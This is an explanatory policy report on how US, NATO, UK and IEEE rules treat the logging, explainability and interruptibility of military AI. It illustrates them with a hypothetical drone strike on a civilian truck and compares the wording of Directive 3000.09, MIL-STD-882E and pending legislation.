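# Logging, explaining and stopping military AI: what standards and policies require

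## What it means to log, explain and stop a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in drone video, rank possible targets and, in some weapons, carry out an attack. When such a system contributes to a wrongful death, people want to know what happened, why, and whether anyone could have prevented it. Rules on military AI are meant to make these questions answerable. Under these rules, a system should record what it did (logging), people should be able to give a usable reason for its output (explaining), and a person or a safety device should be able to halt it (stopping).

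International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, underlies the rules. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect, and must take precautions, such as checking what they are about to hit. Accountability means that an identifiable person or institution must explain an outcome and bear its consequences.

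### The truck

In a hypothetical case, a drone's camera picks up a truck. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, labels the truck a military target with a confidence of 0.82. An operator approves the attack. The drone flies the final 600 metres in 20 seconds, at 30 metres per second, and hits the truck, which turns out to be civilian.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that trucks carrying fleeing civilians could easily trigger a weapon meant for similar trucks that soldiers have taken over. A requisitioned civilian vehicle is also a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, so it can become protected again without any change in its shape.

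### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses nearly the same words, and most other definitions are based on the same capacity (Sari, 2026). Such a weapon need not contain any AI. It strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as a heat pattern or a radar signature. The ICRC counts landmines as a crude example. The Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, has been in service since 1980.

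A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or courses of action for a person who decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares these systems with autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons operate only during the attack phase, while militaries can use decision support at every stage, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software harms nobody until a person acts on the output.

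That makes the person the safeguard, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make that safeguard fail. The law still places the burden on the person. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

Much public debate sorts systems by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of decisions:

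- With a human in the loop, the system applies force only after a person authorises it.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts without authorisation while a person watches and can override it.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes two Ukrainian systems. The Avengers software finds up to 12,000 targets a week in drone and camera feeds, or more than one a minute around the clock, and people validate them. The Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot.

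The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches a human "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised weapons and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous weapons. The match is loose because the Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, since they need no further input to fire even though a supervisor can override them. US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Before the policy was revised in 2023, the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revised directive does not contain it either.

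A weapon's hardware often does not determine which category it belongs to. Operators of the Patriot air-defence missile can fire it manually or switch it to a mode in which it engages targets automatically. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to argue that the categories depend on how a military configures and commands a system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but which, according to its maker's chief executive, attacks only when an operator makes the final decision. Unless the log records which mode was active at the time, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine chose the target.

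The truck drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because the operator selected a particular truck and the drone only guided itself onto it. If the operator had told the drone to attack any military truck it found in the area, the same drone with the same classifier would have been an autonomous weapon, because specifying a type of target does not count as selecting a target. The drone is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition either, since a person had already chosen the target it homed in on. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons as the ICRC defines them would therefore not cover this strike, although the general law of war would.

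### Three separate properties

A decision log is a time-stamped record of what a system sensed, computed, recommended and did, and of what people ordered or approved. For the truck drone, it would hold the video frames, the label and the score, the software version, the moment of approval and the flight path. A good log provides traceability, the ability to trace an outcome to the data, software and people behind it. Auditability also requires that someone outside the operating team can check what happened. The drone is traceable but not auditable if the manufacturer's engineers can reconstruct the strike and a military prosecutor cannot open the files.

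Explainability is the ability to state why a system produced a particular output, in terms a person can use. "The score was above the threshold" is true but useless, whereas an operator could check and dispute "The classifier reacted to the canvas cover and to the armoured vehicle in front". Explainability differs from predictability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) distinguishes a machine that does what people expect from one that does so for intelligible reasons. A classifier could pass every test while its developers remained unable to explain how it did so.

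"Transparency" is an even looser term. It means the degree to which a particular group of people can get the information it needs about how a system works or why it acted. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, uses the term to cover explainability, predictability and reliability, among other things. A government that promises transparency therefore commits itself to little unless it specifies which of these it means and for whom.

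Interruptibility means that a person or a safety device can halt a system's action and bring it to a safe state. Designers have to plan that state as carefully as the stop control, because a drone that switched off during its final attack run would still come down somewhere. They have to choose a fail-safe state, the condition the drone enters when it fails or when someone stops it, such as climbing away or returning to base. They also have to decide what it does on lost link, when communication with the operator breaks. If it continues the attack by default, the operator cannot stop it once the link is jammed.

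A system can have any of these properties without the others. Even if the truck drone stored everything, an investigator could run the same frame through the same software, get 0.82 again and still not know why. With a drone that has a dependable abort button but no recorder, the operator can stop it, but nobody can establish afterwards whether the operator tried. A simple landmine is easy to explain, because it explodes when a foot presses its plate, but it keeps no record and no operator can abort it.

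### Why a readable network is still opaque

Many modern classifiers are neural networks. An engineer can read every number inside one and still not know why it gave its answer. This is called opacity, meaning that people can see a system's inputs and outputs but not the reasons linking them.

The calculation itself holds no mystery. The image enters as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The network multiplies them by stored numbers, its weights, and adds up the products. In a common design it then sets any negative sums to zero and passes the results to another layer, which does the same with different weights. At the end, if there are only two labels, two scores come out: m for "military" and c for "civilian". A standard formula turns them into a confidence:

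confidence = e^m / (e^m + e^c)

A confidence of 0.82 means that m is larger than c by about 1.5. A log could hold every step.

The weights are hard to interpret because a program, not a person, set them during training. The program runs the network on a large set of labelled pictures and repeatedly adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the errors. There is generally no single weight for "gun mount" or "canvas cover", because each weight helps detect many features and each feature depends on many weights. If most of the military trucks in the training pictures stood on dirt tracks, the network may have learned to react to dirt, and nobody would find that written anywhere in the file. By contrast, a person can read, object to and correct a hand-written rule such as "military if it has a gun mount". Publishing a secret network's weights would end the secrecy, but the network would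 remain just as opaque.

The chance that a truck with a score of 0.82 is military also depends on how common military trucks are in the area. Suppose the engineers tested the classifier on pictures in which half the trucks were military, and 82 of every 100 trucks with this score were military. That gives odds of about 4.6 to 1. If the drone then flies over a district where one truck in twenty is military, and each kind of truck looks as it did in the test, the odds shrink by a factor of 19, to about 0.24 to 1. The chance that a truck with this score is military drops to about 19 per cent, but the operator's screen still shows 0.82.

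### Who needs to know what

After the strike on the truck, or just before it, four people would ask for different things.

- An investigator would want the original frames, the software version and the data behind it, what the operator's screen displayed and for how long, the exact time of the approval, and any attempt to abort.
- The operator would want to know, before approving, what in the image produced the label and how often a score of 0.82 is wrong in this sort of place. During the final run, the operator would want to know whether the abort command still works and how many seconds remain.
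- A commander would want to know whether this was one bad call or a fault in every drone of the type, and whether to ground them.
- The victim's family would want to know who decided, why that person took the truck for a military one, whether anyone could have stopped the drone, and who will answer for it.

The operator has only seconds to read a file, so one that suits an investigator with months to study it may be useless to the operator. The family is in the worst position because it has no access to the system and no say over what the military releases. Even a complete log helps the family only if someone with access chooses, or has a duty, to disclose its contents.

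### "Shall", "should" and the documents they appear in

In technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. If a standard says "the drone shall record the classifier's output", a maker can't claim to meet it unless the drone does so. If the standard says "should" instead, the maker can leave out the recorder and still claim conformity. The Pentagon's directive uses "will" and "must" for orders, and reserves "should" for matters such as when officials document that a weapon is exempt from senior review.

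A firmly worded requirement can still set a soft standard. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original US directive, observed in *NOTEWORTHY* that the 2023 revision calls for testing to "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon, where the earlier text used "ensure".

The kind of document matters at least as much as the verb. A treaty, such as the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, binds the states that join it. A directive is an order from a ministry to its own people. It does not bind other countries, outsiders can rarely enforce it, and the ministry can rewrite or waive it. The US directive on autonomous weapons lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and Just Security reports that the White House has given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the whole directive.

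A standard is a technical specification, usually from a professional or industry body. One example is IEEE 7001, on transparency, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory. A white paper sets out a view and is not binding, though it can show how a government interprets its own rules. For example, the US directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, described "appropriate" as a flexible term. A report that "the rules require a log" could therefore mean that international law obliges states to keep one, or only that someone has recommended it.

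Participants in the debate take five positions. Defence ministries treat logging and stopping as part of weapon safety, while IEEE and civil standards bodies treat transparency as something to measure. Treaty supporters want traceability and human control to be legal duties. Critics reply that if a system is too opaque for anyone to be responsible for its actions, keeping records does not restore that responsibility. Others object that fixed requirements are too great a handicap in combat. The dispute is mainly about four questions: what a decision log can show about why a system acted, whether a person can stop a system in time, whether a recorded approval is evidence of human judgment, and whether records lead to anyone being held accountable for harm.

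## Defence ministries: logging and stopping as part of weapon safety

Defence ministries already have a process for keeping weapons from killing the wrong people. Engineers list the ways a weapon could fail and add safeguards, testers try to break it, lawyers review whether troops could use it lawfully, and an official has to sign off before any unit receives it. The ministries think recorders and stop controls belong in that process, like other safety features such as the safety catch.

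There is a good case for treating logging and stopping as part of weapon safety. Engineers have to plan a recorder while they design the drone, because memory and power add weight and nobody can recover data that the drone never stored. Officials can also enforce requirements at this stage, by refusing to field a weapon that fails its tests or to pay for one that breaches its contract. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study by the research organisation CNA for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) argue that ethical principles are too subjective to act on until someone turns them into "measurable and testable contractual obligations". They also list benefits that give armed forces their own reasons to keep logs: better tactics and technology, shared lessons and support for legal accountability.

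Ordinary weapon rules also cover weapons that a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss. For example, the truck drone would have to pass safety tests and a legal review.

The same institution writes the requirements, runs the tests and grants the exceptions, which is an obvious concern. How much this matters depends on how firm the requirements are.

### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

The main American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. A 2023 revision replaced the original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The two versions compare as follows on stopping and recording.

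| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivation | Clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions | Same wording, plus a principle that AI systems showing unintended behaviour can be disengaged or deactivated |
| Engagements that overrun | If the weapon cannot finish in the intended time, it terminates or "seeks" operator input before continuing | Adds geographic area and other limits; the weapon terminates or "obtains" input |
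| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select and engage new targets when the link fails | No such clause; degraded communications and jamming appear among the causes of "failure" |
| Operator feedback | "Traceable" feedback on system status | "Transparent" feedback, and an interface that makes clear, for example, which actions fall to the operator and which to the system |
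| Auditable technology and data | No clause | Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain |

The deactivation clause covers a procedure for switching off "system functions", but that procedure may not include a way to call off an attack in progress. The Department of Defense's 2023 text includes that ability in the definition of only one category, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The truck drone is semi-autonomous, so the definition does not apply to it. The principle about unintended behaviour does not clearly cover this case either, because a drone that flies at the truck its operator chose is doing what its designers intended.

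The change from "seek" to "obtain" is small but useful when an engagement overruns its limits. Under the 2012 wording, a weapon could request input, receive none and arguably continue. The 2023 wording requires it to receive input, so a weapon that has overrun its limits and lost its link must terminate the engagement. Setting the limits is harder. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The drones may still be inside their permitted area and time, but it is unclear whether they are allowed to search for individual tanks, or whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible for what they hit.

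The 2023 directive's review requirement partly makes up for the loss of the communications clause. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and the directive requires senior review of weapons with such a mode unless an exemption applies. But the 2012 version gave engineers a plain design rule, which they now have to work out from the definitions. Neither version would stop the truck drone from continuing towards the truck after losing its link, since the operator had already selected that target.

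The significance of the change from "traceable" to "transparent" feedback is unclear, because neither version defines its term. If "traceable" meant that someone could later reconstruct what the operator saw, the revision removed the only wording in the interface clause that suggested keeping a record.

The clause on auditable technology, the main addition of 2023, is heavily qualified. It requires designers to give "relevant personnel" what is "appropriate", in proportion to the potential consequences. A drone that only its own programme office could audit might therefore comply.

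### Who must comply, and who can waive the rules

The directive binds every part of the Department of Defense. The heads of the military services must design weapons that comply, and combatant commanders must use them as the department tested and approved them. The directive applies to manufacturers only through their contracts. Its design clauses cover both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so the truck drone needs an understandable interface and deactivation procedures.

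The truck drone does not need the directive's senior review, in which three top officials approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The review covers autonomous weapons but exempts some, such as operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming attacks. Stumborg and colleagues reported in December 2021, nine years after the review was introduced, that nobody had put forward a weapon that required it.

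The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Software that ranks targets on a headquarters computer can therefore influence many strikes without being subject to it. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

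In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary can waive only the senior review requirements, so the clauses on feedback, deactivation and auditable technology still apply. The 2012 text expressly protected the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 text dropped that protection, so a waiver can remove the senior officials' check that the legal review is complete. A separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

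That duty can still come under time pressure. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a 10-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. He also barred the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

The directive does not require weapons to log their decisions in operation. Its closest provisions are about test data. The Pentagon's director of operational testing sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, and programmes collect system data as the director instructs. Before an autonomous weapon that needs review is fielded, the senior officials also check that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, inputs and use that could cause failures.

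All of this serves mainly to show when a weapon needs fixing or retesting. It might show, for example, that the drone's classifier confuses canvas-topped trucks with military ones in one district. But it does not have to preserve the image, the score and the approval from any single strike.

The testing director could probably close much of this gap without a new directive by adding a decision log requirement to the data standards. But the office may lack the capacity to do this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

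### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It required the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, to issue an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year.

There is no public sign that the Pentagon met it. On 24 October, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* still described the update only as something the memorandum had required, and no new text had been reported by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly. In April it revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, and the change became public only when Bloomberg reviewed the document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The 2023 text remains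 the latest public version.

The memorandum suggests what an update might contain. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This is looser than the 2023 principle about disengaging or deactivating a system. Correcting the truck drone's classifier a month after the strike would arguably count as corrective action. Monitoring outcomes implies collecting some data, but the definition does not require a lasting record.

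The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. For the truck drone, this would rule out a remote off-switch controlled by the manufacturer. If the manufacturer discovered a fault in the classifier, it would have to persuade the government to ground the fleet.

*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advised clients that the update could radically change American policy on AI in warfare. The firm made this prediction a week after the signing, before anyone outside the government could have seen a draft. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who will conduct it. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter how the new directive would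 protect Americans from autonomous weapons, and argued that it would put civilians at greater risk.

### Grading the truck drone's software

The 2023 directive requires system safety in line with Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general method for identifying and grading hazards. The 2012 directive did not cite it. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its likelihood. Software does not wear out at a measurable rate, so the standard replaces likelihood with a control category, which reflects how far a software mistake can go before something else catches it:

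- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls dangerous hardware and nothing can intervene in time.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous: the software has control, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene. This category also includes displays that require an operator to act immediately to prevent an accident.
- Category 3, redundant fault-tolerant: someone or something else must complete the software's command, or the software informs a critical decision, and several independent safeguards back it up.
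- Category 4, influential: the software gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting on it.
- Category 5: the software has no effect on safety.

Severity runs from catastrophic, which includes any death, to negligible. The two together give an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
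|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The standard deals with unintentional harm. The operator meant to hit the truck, so the grading works only if engineers treat the wrong label as the start of the accident. Mislabelling the truck can kill civilians, which puts the drone in the catastrophic column.

The guidance software that flies the last 600 metres belongs in category 2 while the operator can still abort, and in category 1 if jamming has cut the link. Either category gives an index of 1.

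The classifier is harder to place. It only proposes a label, which an operator has to approve, so category 3 and an index of 2 seem to fit. But category 3 is meant for software with several independent safeguards, and the only one here is an operator who looks at the same image with the label already on it. A strict engineer could therefore choose category 2, which gives an index of 1, while a lenient one could call the classifier "influential", which gives an index of 3. If the operator instead told the drone to attack any military truck it found and could not intervene, the classifier would be in category 1.

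The choice determines how much checking the software gets. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 drops the design analysis as well. If a programme does not complete the index 1 work, it must document the risk as high, and its manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

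This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it has two weaknesses in the truck case. First, the grade depends on how good a safeguard the operator is, so automation bias can make a classifier more dangerous than its category suggests. Second, the most demanding extra step, code analysis, was designed for software that people write line by line. The code that runs a neural network may be short and correct while the fault lies in the weights or the training pictures. Index 1 therefore provides less assurance for the classifier than for conventional guidance software.

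The standard also requires engineers to keep a hazard tracking system, which records known dangers and what the programme did about them. An investigator could use it to check whether anyone had foreseen the confusion between trucks, but it would contain nothing about the strike itself.

A bill from US Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed uses a much simpler scale (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). It sorts autonomous weapons into those that pose little or no risk to life if they fail to act as designed and those that pose moderate to high risk. The truck drone would fall into the higher-risk group however diligent its operator was. The bill's summary, *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026), adds that operators must be able to monitor any deployed AI system, detect unintended behaviour and manually disengage or deactivate it.

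### Records of how the software was made

Stumborg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of audit log. Pre-operational logs document where a system's data, software and hardware came from and who worked on them, up to delivery. Operational logs record the system's inputs and actions once it is in use. American rules are much more developed for pre-operational logs.

The latest example is an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that software teams must now record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software" in a package of evidence that accompanies the software. The instruction treats AI-written code as unverified, requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and holds developers fully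 accountable for the result. According to MeriTalk, AI services that the department approves for proprietary software must also let designated authorities audit and monitor their use.

Suppose an AI coding tool had written part of the truck drone's tracking software. Under the instruction, an investigator should be able to find out which model wrote it and which datasets the team used to test it. If the same faulty code had gone into other drones, the record would help the investigator find them. The clause also covers the pictures used to train the classifier only if officials count training a network as generating software. The stated aim of tracing "AI-driven components" suggests that they should.

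The record ends before the drone takes off, so it can't show which frame the classifier processed over the road or when the operator approved the attack. The instruction does require continuous monitoring of performance benchmarks while an AI capability is in use, but a benchmark is an average over many cases, so the family of the people in the truck couldn't use it to find out what happened in that attack.

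### What "traceable" and "governable" mean

The Pentagon uses "traceable" in a different sense from the ordinary one. Traceability is one of five ethical principles for AI that it adopted in February 2020, and the 2023 directive makes them binding on weapons that use AI. An AI capability is "traceable" if relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The principle doesn't require anyone to be able to trace a particular death to the video frame and the approval that led to it, so a well-documented drone with no recorder could meet it.

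"Governable" is closer to its ordinary meaning. The department commits to designing AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate when it shows unintended behaviour. The principle sets no time limit for stopping the system, so an abort command that takes 30 seconds would comply with the wording, even though the truck drone's final run lasts 20 seconds.

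NATO's principles, which the allies adopted in October 2021, follow the American ones closely. They combine explainability with traceability and state that AI should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review procedures. Their governability principle states that people should be able to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system. NATO adds an explicit principle of lawfulness. The principles are political commitments, and each ally decides how to turn them into orders.

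The UK Ministry of Defence uses different terms in its five principles, which are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The responsibility principle requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life, and the understanding principle requires designers to build in ways for the relevant people to understand the system's outputs. None of the five principles mentions a log or an off-switch.

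Joint Service Publication 936, which the ministry issued in November 2024, turns these principles into instructions for its staff. Under it, defence organisations appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, who answers for how they apply the policy. This makes accountability clearer than a list of principles could. But the officer can find out what happened to the truck only if someone specified a recorder.

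### From principle to requirement

The CNA study shows how much work that specification takes. It extracted 565 possible sources of risk from hundreds of documents by both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. It phrased each risk as a question, which an acquisition office could turn into a "shall" statement in a contract. A commander could also use the questions as a checklist before an operation. The study grouped them under 13 headings, including command and control, continuity of legal accountability and the two kinds of audit log. It also recommended making features that support ethical use a mandatory performance requirement.

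Even 565 questions are only a starting point. The heading on operational logs calls for a record of inputs, actions, interactions and outcomes. To apply it to the truck drone, an engineer has to decide whether "inputs" means all the video or only the frames that the classifier labelled, and whether the operator's screen counts as an interaction. Because the drone blows up when it reaches the truck, a workable requirement might be that it shall transmit every labelled frame, with its score and software version, to a ground station within one second. A tester could check that in an afternoon, but the drone would fail the requirement whenever an enemy jammed the link. To keep the log despite jamming, the drone would need a memory unit that survives the explosion, which would add weight and cost.

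Requirements can also conflict. The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms, which keep an enemy from reading a captured weapon's data, and technology that relevant personnel can audit. Hindustan Times describes a July 2026 attack in which a Russian drone with no radio link to its operators killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian specialists could determine what its developers had trained it to attack because the computer module in the wreckage was unencrypted. Proper anti-tamper protection would have made that much harder. An American drone could meet both requirements if the US military held the decryption keys, but outside investigators would then depend on the Pentagon's cooperation.

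KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, which surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most of the 10 had taken at least first steps towards the six "responsible AI" tenets that the department set out in a 2021 memo. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

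The survey covered only ten projects, some at an early stage. But it weakens the claim that ordinary engineering will provide logging, because that claim depends on each project's requirements including the principles. The director of the review, Alissa Czyz, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction. The division that helps projects apply them had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

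Congress could make the missing log a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require autonomous weapons to have a means of intervention or termination and to record the data and logic used to select targets. It would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate bill from Senator Mark Kelly, available on GovInfo, would also require records of human operators' actions, detailed enough for a review after the engagement. For the truck drone, those records would include the approval and any attempt to abort.

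Neither text was law by 17 November 2026. According to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the House and Senate still had to negotiate and pass a common version of the defence bill, and disputes over spending and Iran made its prospects uncertain.

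## IEEE and civil standards bodies: transparency as something to measure

If Congress requires autonomous weapons to record the logic behind their choice of targets, someone will still have to decide whether a given recorder is good enough. Civil robotics engineers faced this problem some years ago because most AI ethics guidelines called for transparency but defined it too vaguely to test. They devised a scale for measuring it. A tester checks a machine for particular features, such as a data recorder, and scores it separately for each group of people who might need information from it.

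The scale is in IEEE 7001-2021. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol, chaired the group that wrote it. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active, with board approval in December 2021 and publication in March 2022.

### The case for a scale

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explained the reasoning behind the standard while it was still a draft. It cites a survey of 84 sets of AI guidelines, 73 of which included transparency, more than any other principle. But definitions differ: a European Commission expert group treats transparency as a mix of traceability, explainability and communication, while the OECD treats it as a means of understanding and challenging a system's decisions. The working group wanted a single definition that engineers could build to and testers could check systems against.

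Winfield and his co-authors accept that transparency isn't a physical quantity, like energy consumption, that an instrument could measure, but they point out that its effects differ in observable ways. An investigator may be able to draw up a detailed timeline of one accident but discover nothing about the causes of another. Much of the difference comes from features that the designers chose to include or leave out. The standard therefore lists such features in rising order of difficulty, and at each level the tester decides, yes or no, whether the feature is demonstrably present.

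The scale runs from 0 to 5. The working group decided that the levels should push designers beyond good current practice. Levels that only described current practice would have given most well-designed machines high scores immediately. Level 1 generally covers features that a well-designed machine would already have, while some of the higher levels require features that researchers were still learning to build.

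The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a person with a stake in it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to that person. Giving the lawyer for the truck victims' family a file of several million weights would not meet the last condition. This definition is stricter than the Pentagon's "auditable", which doesn't specify what an auditor should be able to learn.

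### Five groups and their levels

The standard has a separate set of levels for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A score for one group implies nothing about the others. Winfield and colleagues give the draft levels for investigators and users in a shortened form that applies to robots:

| Level | Accident investigators | Users |
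|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | A logger that stores time-stamped sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, such as steering movements | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | As level 2, but the logger follows an existing open or industry standard and also stores high-level decisions | A function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" |
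| 4 | As level 3, plus the reasons for those decisions | A function that answers questions of the form "what would you do if …?" |
| 5 | As level 4, plus tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log | Not defined |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets all the lower levels. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer could supply the simulation without the written manual.

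In the truck case, the difference between levels 2 and 3 would matter a great deal to investigators. A level 2 log would hold the video frames, the operator's approval, any abort command and the drone's movements. It wouldn't have to hold the label "military" or the score of 0.82, because those are internal computations rather than sensor inputs, commands or movements. An investigator could prove that the operator had approved the strike but might be unable to show what the software had reported to the operator beforehand.

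Level 3 fills that gap if a label counts as a high-level decision. It also requires a recognised data format, and in 2021 there was none for robots in general, so a drone maker that recorded every decision in its own format would have stayed at level 2. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft format for robots that interact with people, but the field for a decision and its reason is optional.

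Level 4 is meant to let an investigator learn why something happened. IEEE's article *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* illustrates the problem with driverless cars, whose simple event recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. For a neural network, it is hard to say what counts as a reason. A tester who checked only that the log contained reasons could accept "the score was above the threshold", while a stricter tester would reject it as meaningless to an investigator. The stricter tester is probably right, but then the answer to the yes-or-no question depends on the tester's judgment at the level where the truck case is hardest.

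Winfield and colleagues ask whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand how it behaves, as can happen with deep neural networks. They leave the question unanswered.

No level of the shortened scale covers what the operator's screen displayed, how long anyone must keep the log or who has a right to open it, though an investigator would want all three.

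When the draft came out, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. An explanation of the attack would come too late for the truck drone's operator, so a level 3 function would help only if the operator could question the label before approving the strike. Level 4 might be more useful because the operator could ask, "What would you do if the link failed now?" That question has a definite answer that the designers already know, and the operator needs it before the final run starts.

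More explanation could also do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, and warn that this could add to automation bias. If a fluent account of the canvas cover and the nearby armoured vehicle made the operator less likely to look at the picture, the drone would score higher on transparency for users while its main safeguard weakened.

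For the remaining groups, the levels work as follows:

- **The public and bystanders.** At level 1, a system should be hard to mistake for anything but an autonomous system and should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects.
- **Safety certifiers.** The lowest level requires documents that show how the maker checked the system. Higher levels may involve a simulation, then source code and everything needed to repeat the tests, including the make-up and origin of the training data.
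- **Lawyers and expert witnesses.** In the paper's examples, the levels rise from certified quality management (level 1) through an ethical risk assessment (level 2) and a process of ethical governance (level 3) to complete audit trails for all of these (level 4).

A certifier at one of the higher levels could have caught the problem with the truck classifier's scores by asking whether half the trucks where the drone would fly were military, as they were in the test pictures. The levels for lawyers are less helpful to the family because they mostly concern how the manufacturer runs its business. To establish what happened to the truck, a lawyer would depend on the investigator's log.

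### A low minimum and a wide scope

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A user manual is enough for level 1, so the truck drone would comply if it came with a manual, even if it had no recorder. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and that a system should be described by its full set of scores. They also expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels than others, but under the draft, whoever carries out the ethical risk assessment chooses the levels. A buyer can use the standard to state a requirement precisely, but it doesn't specify how high the requirement should be.

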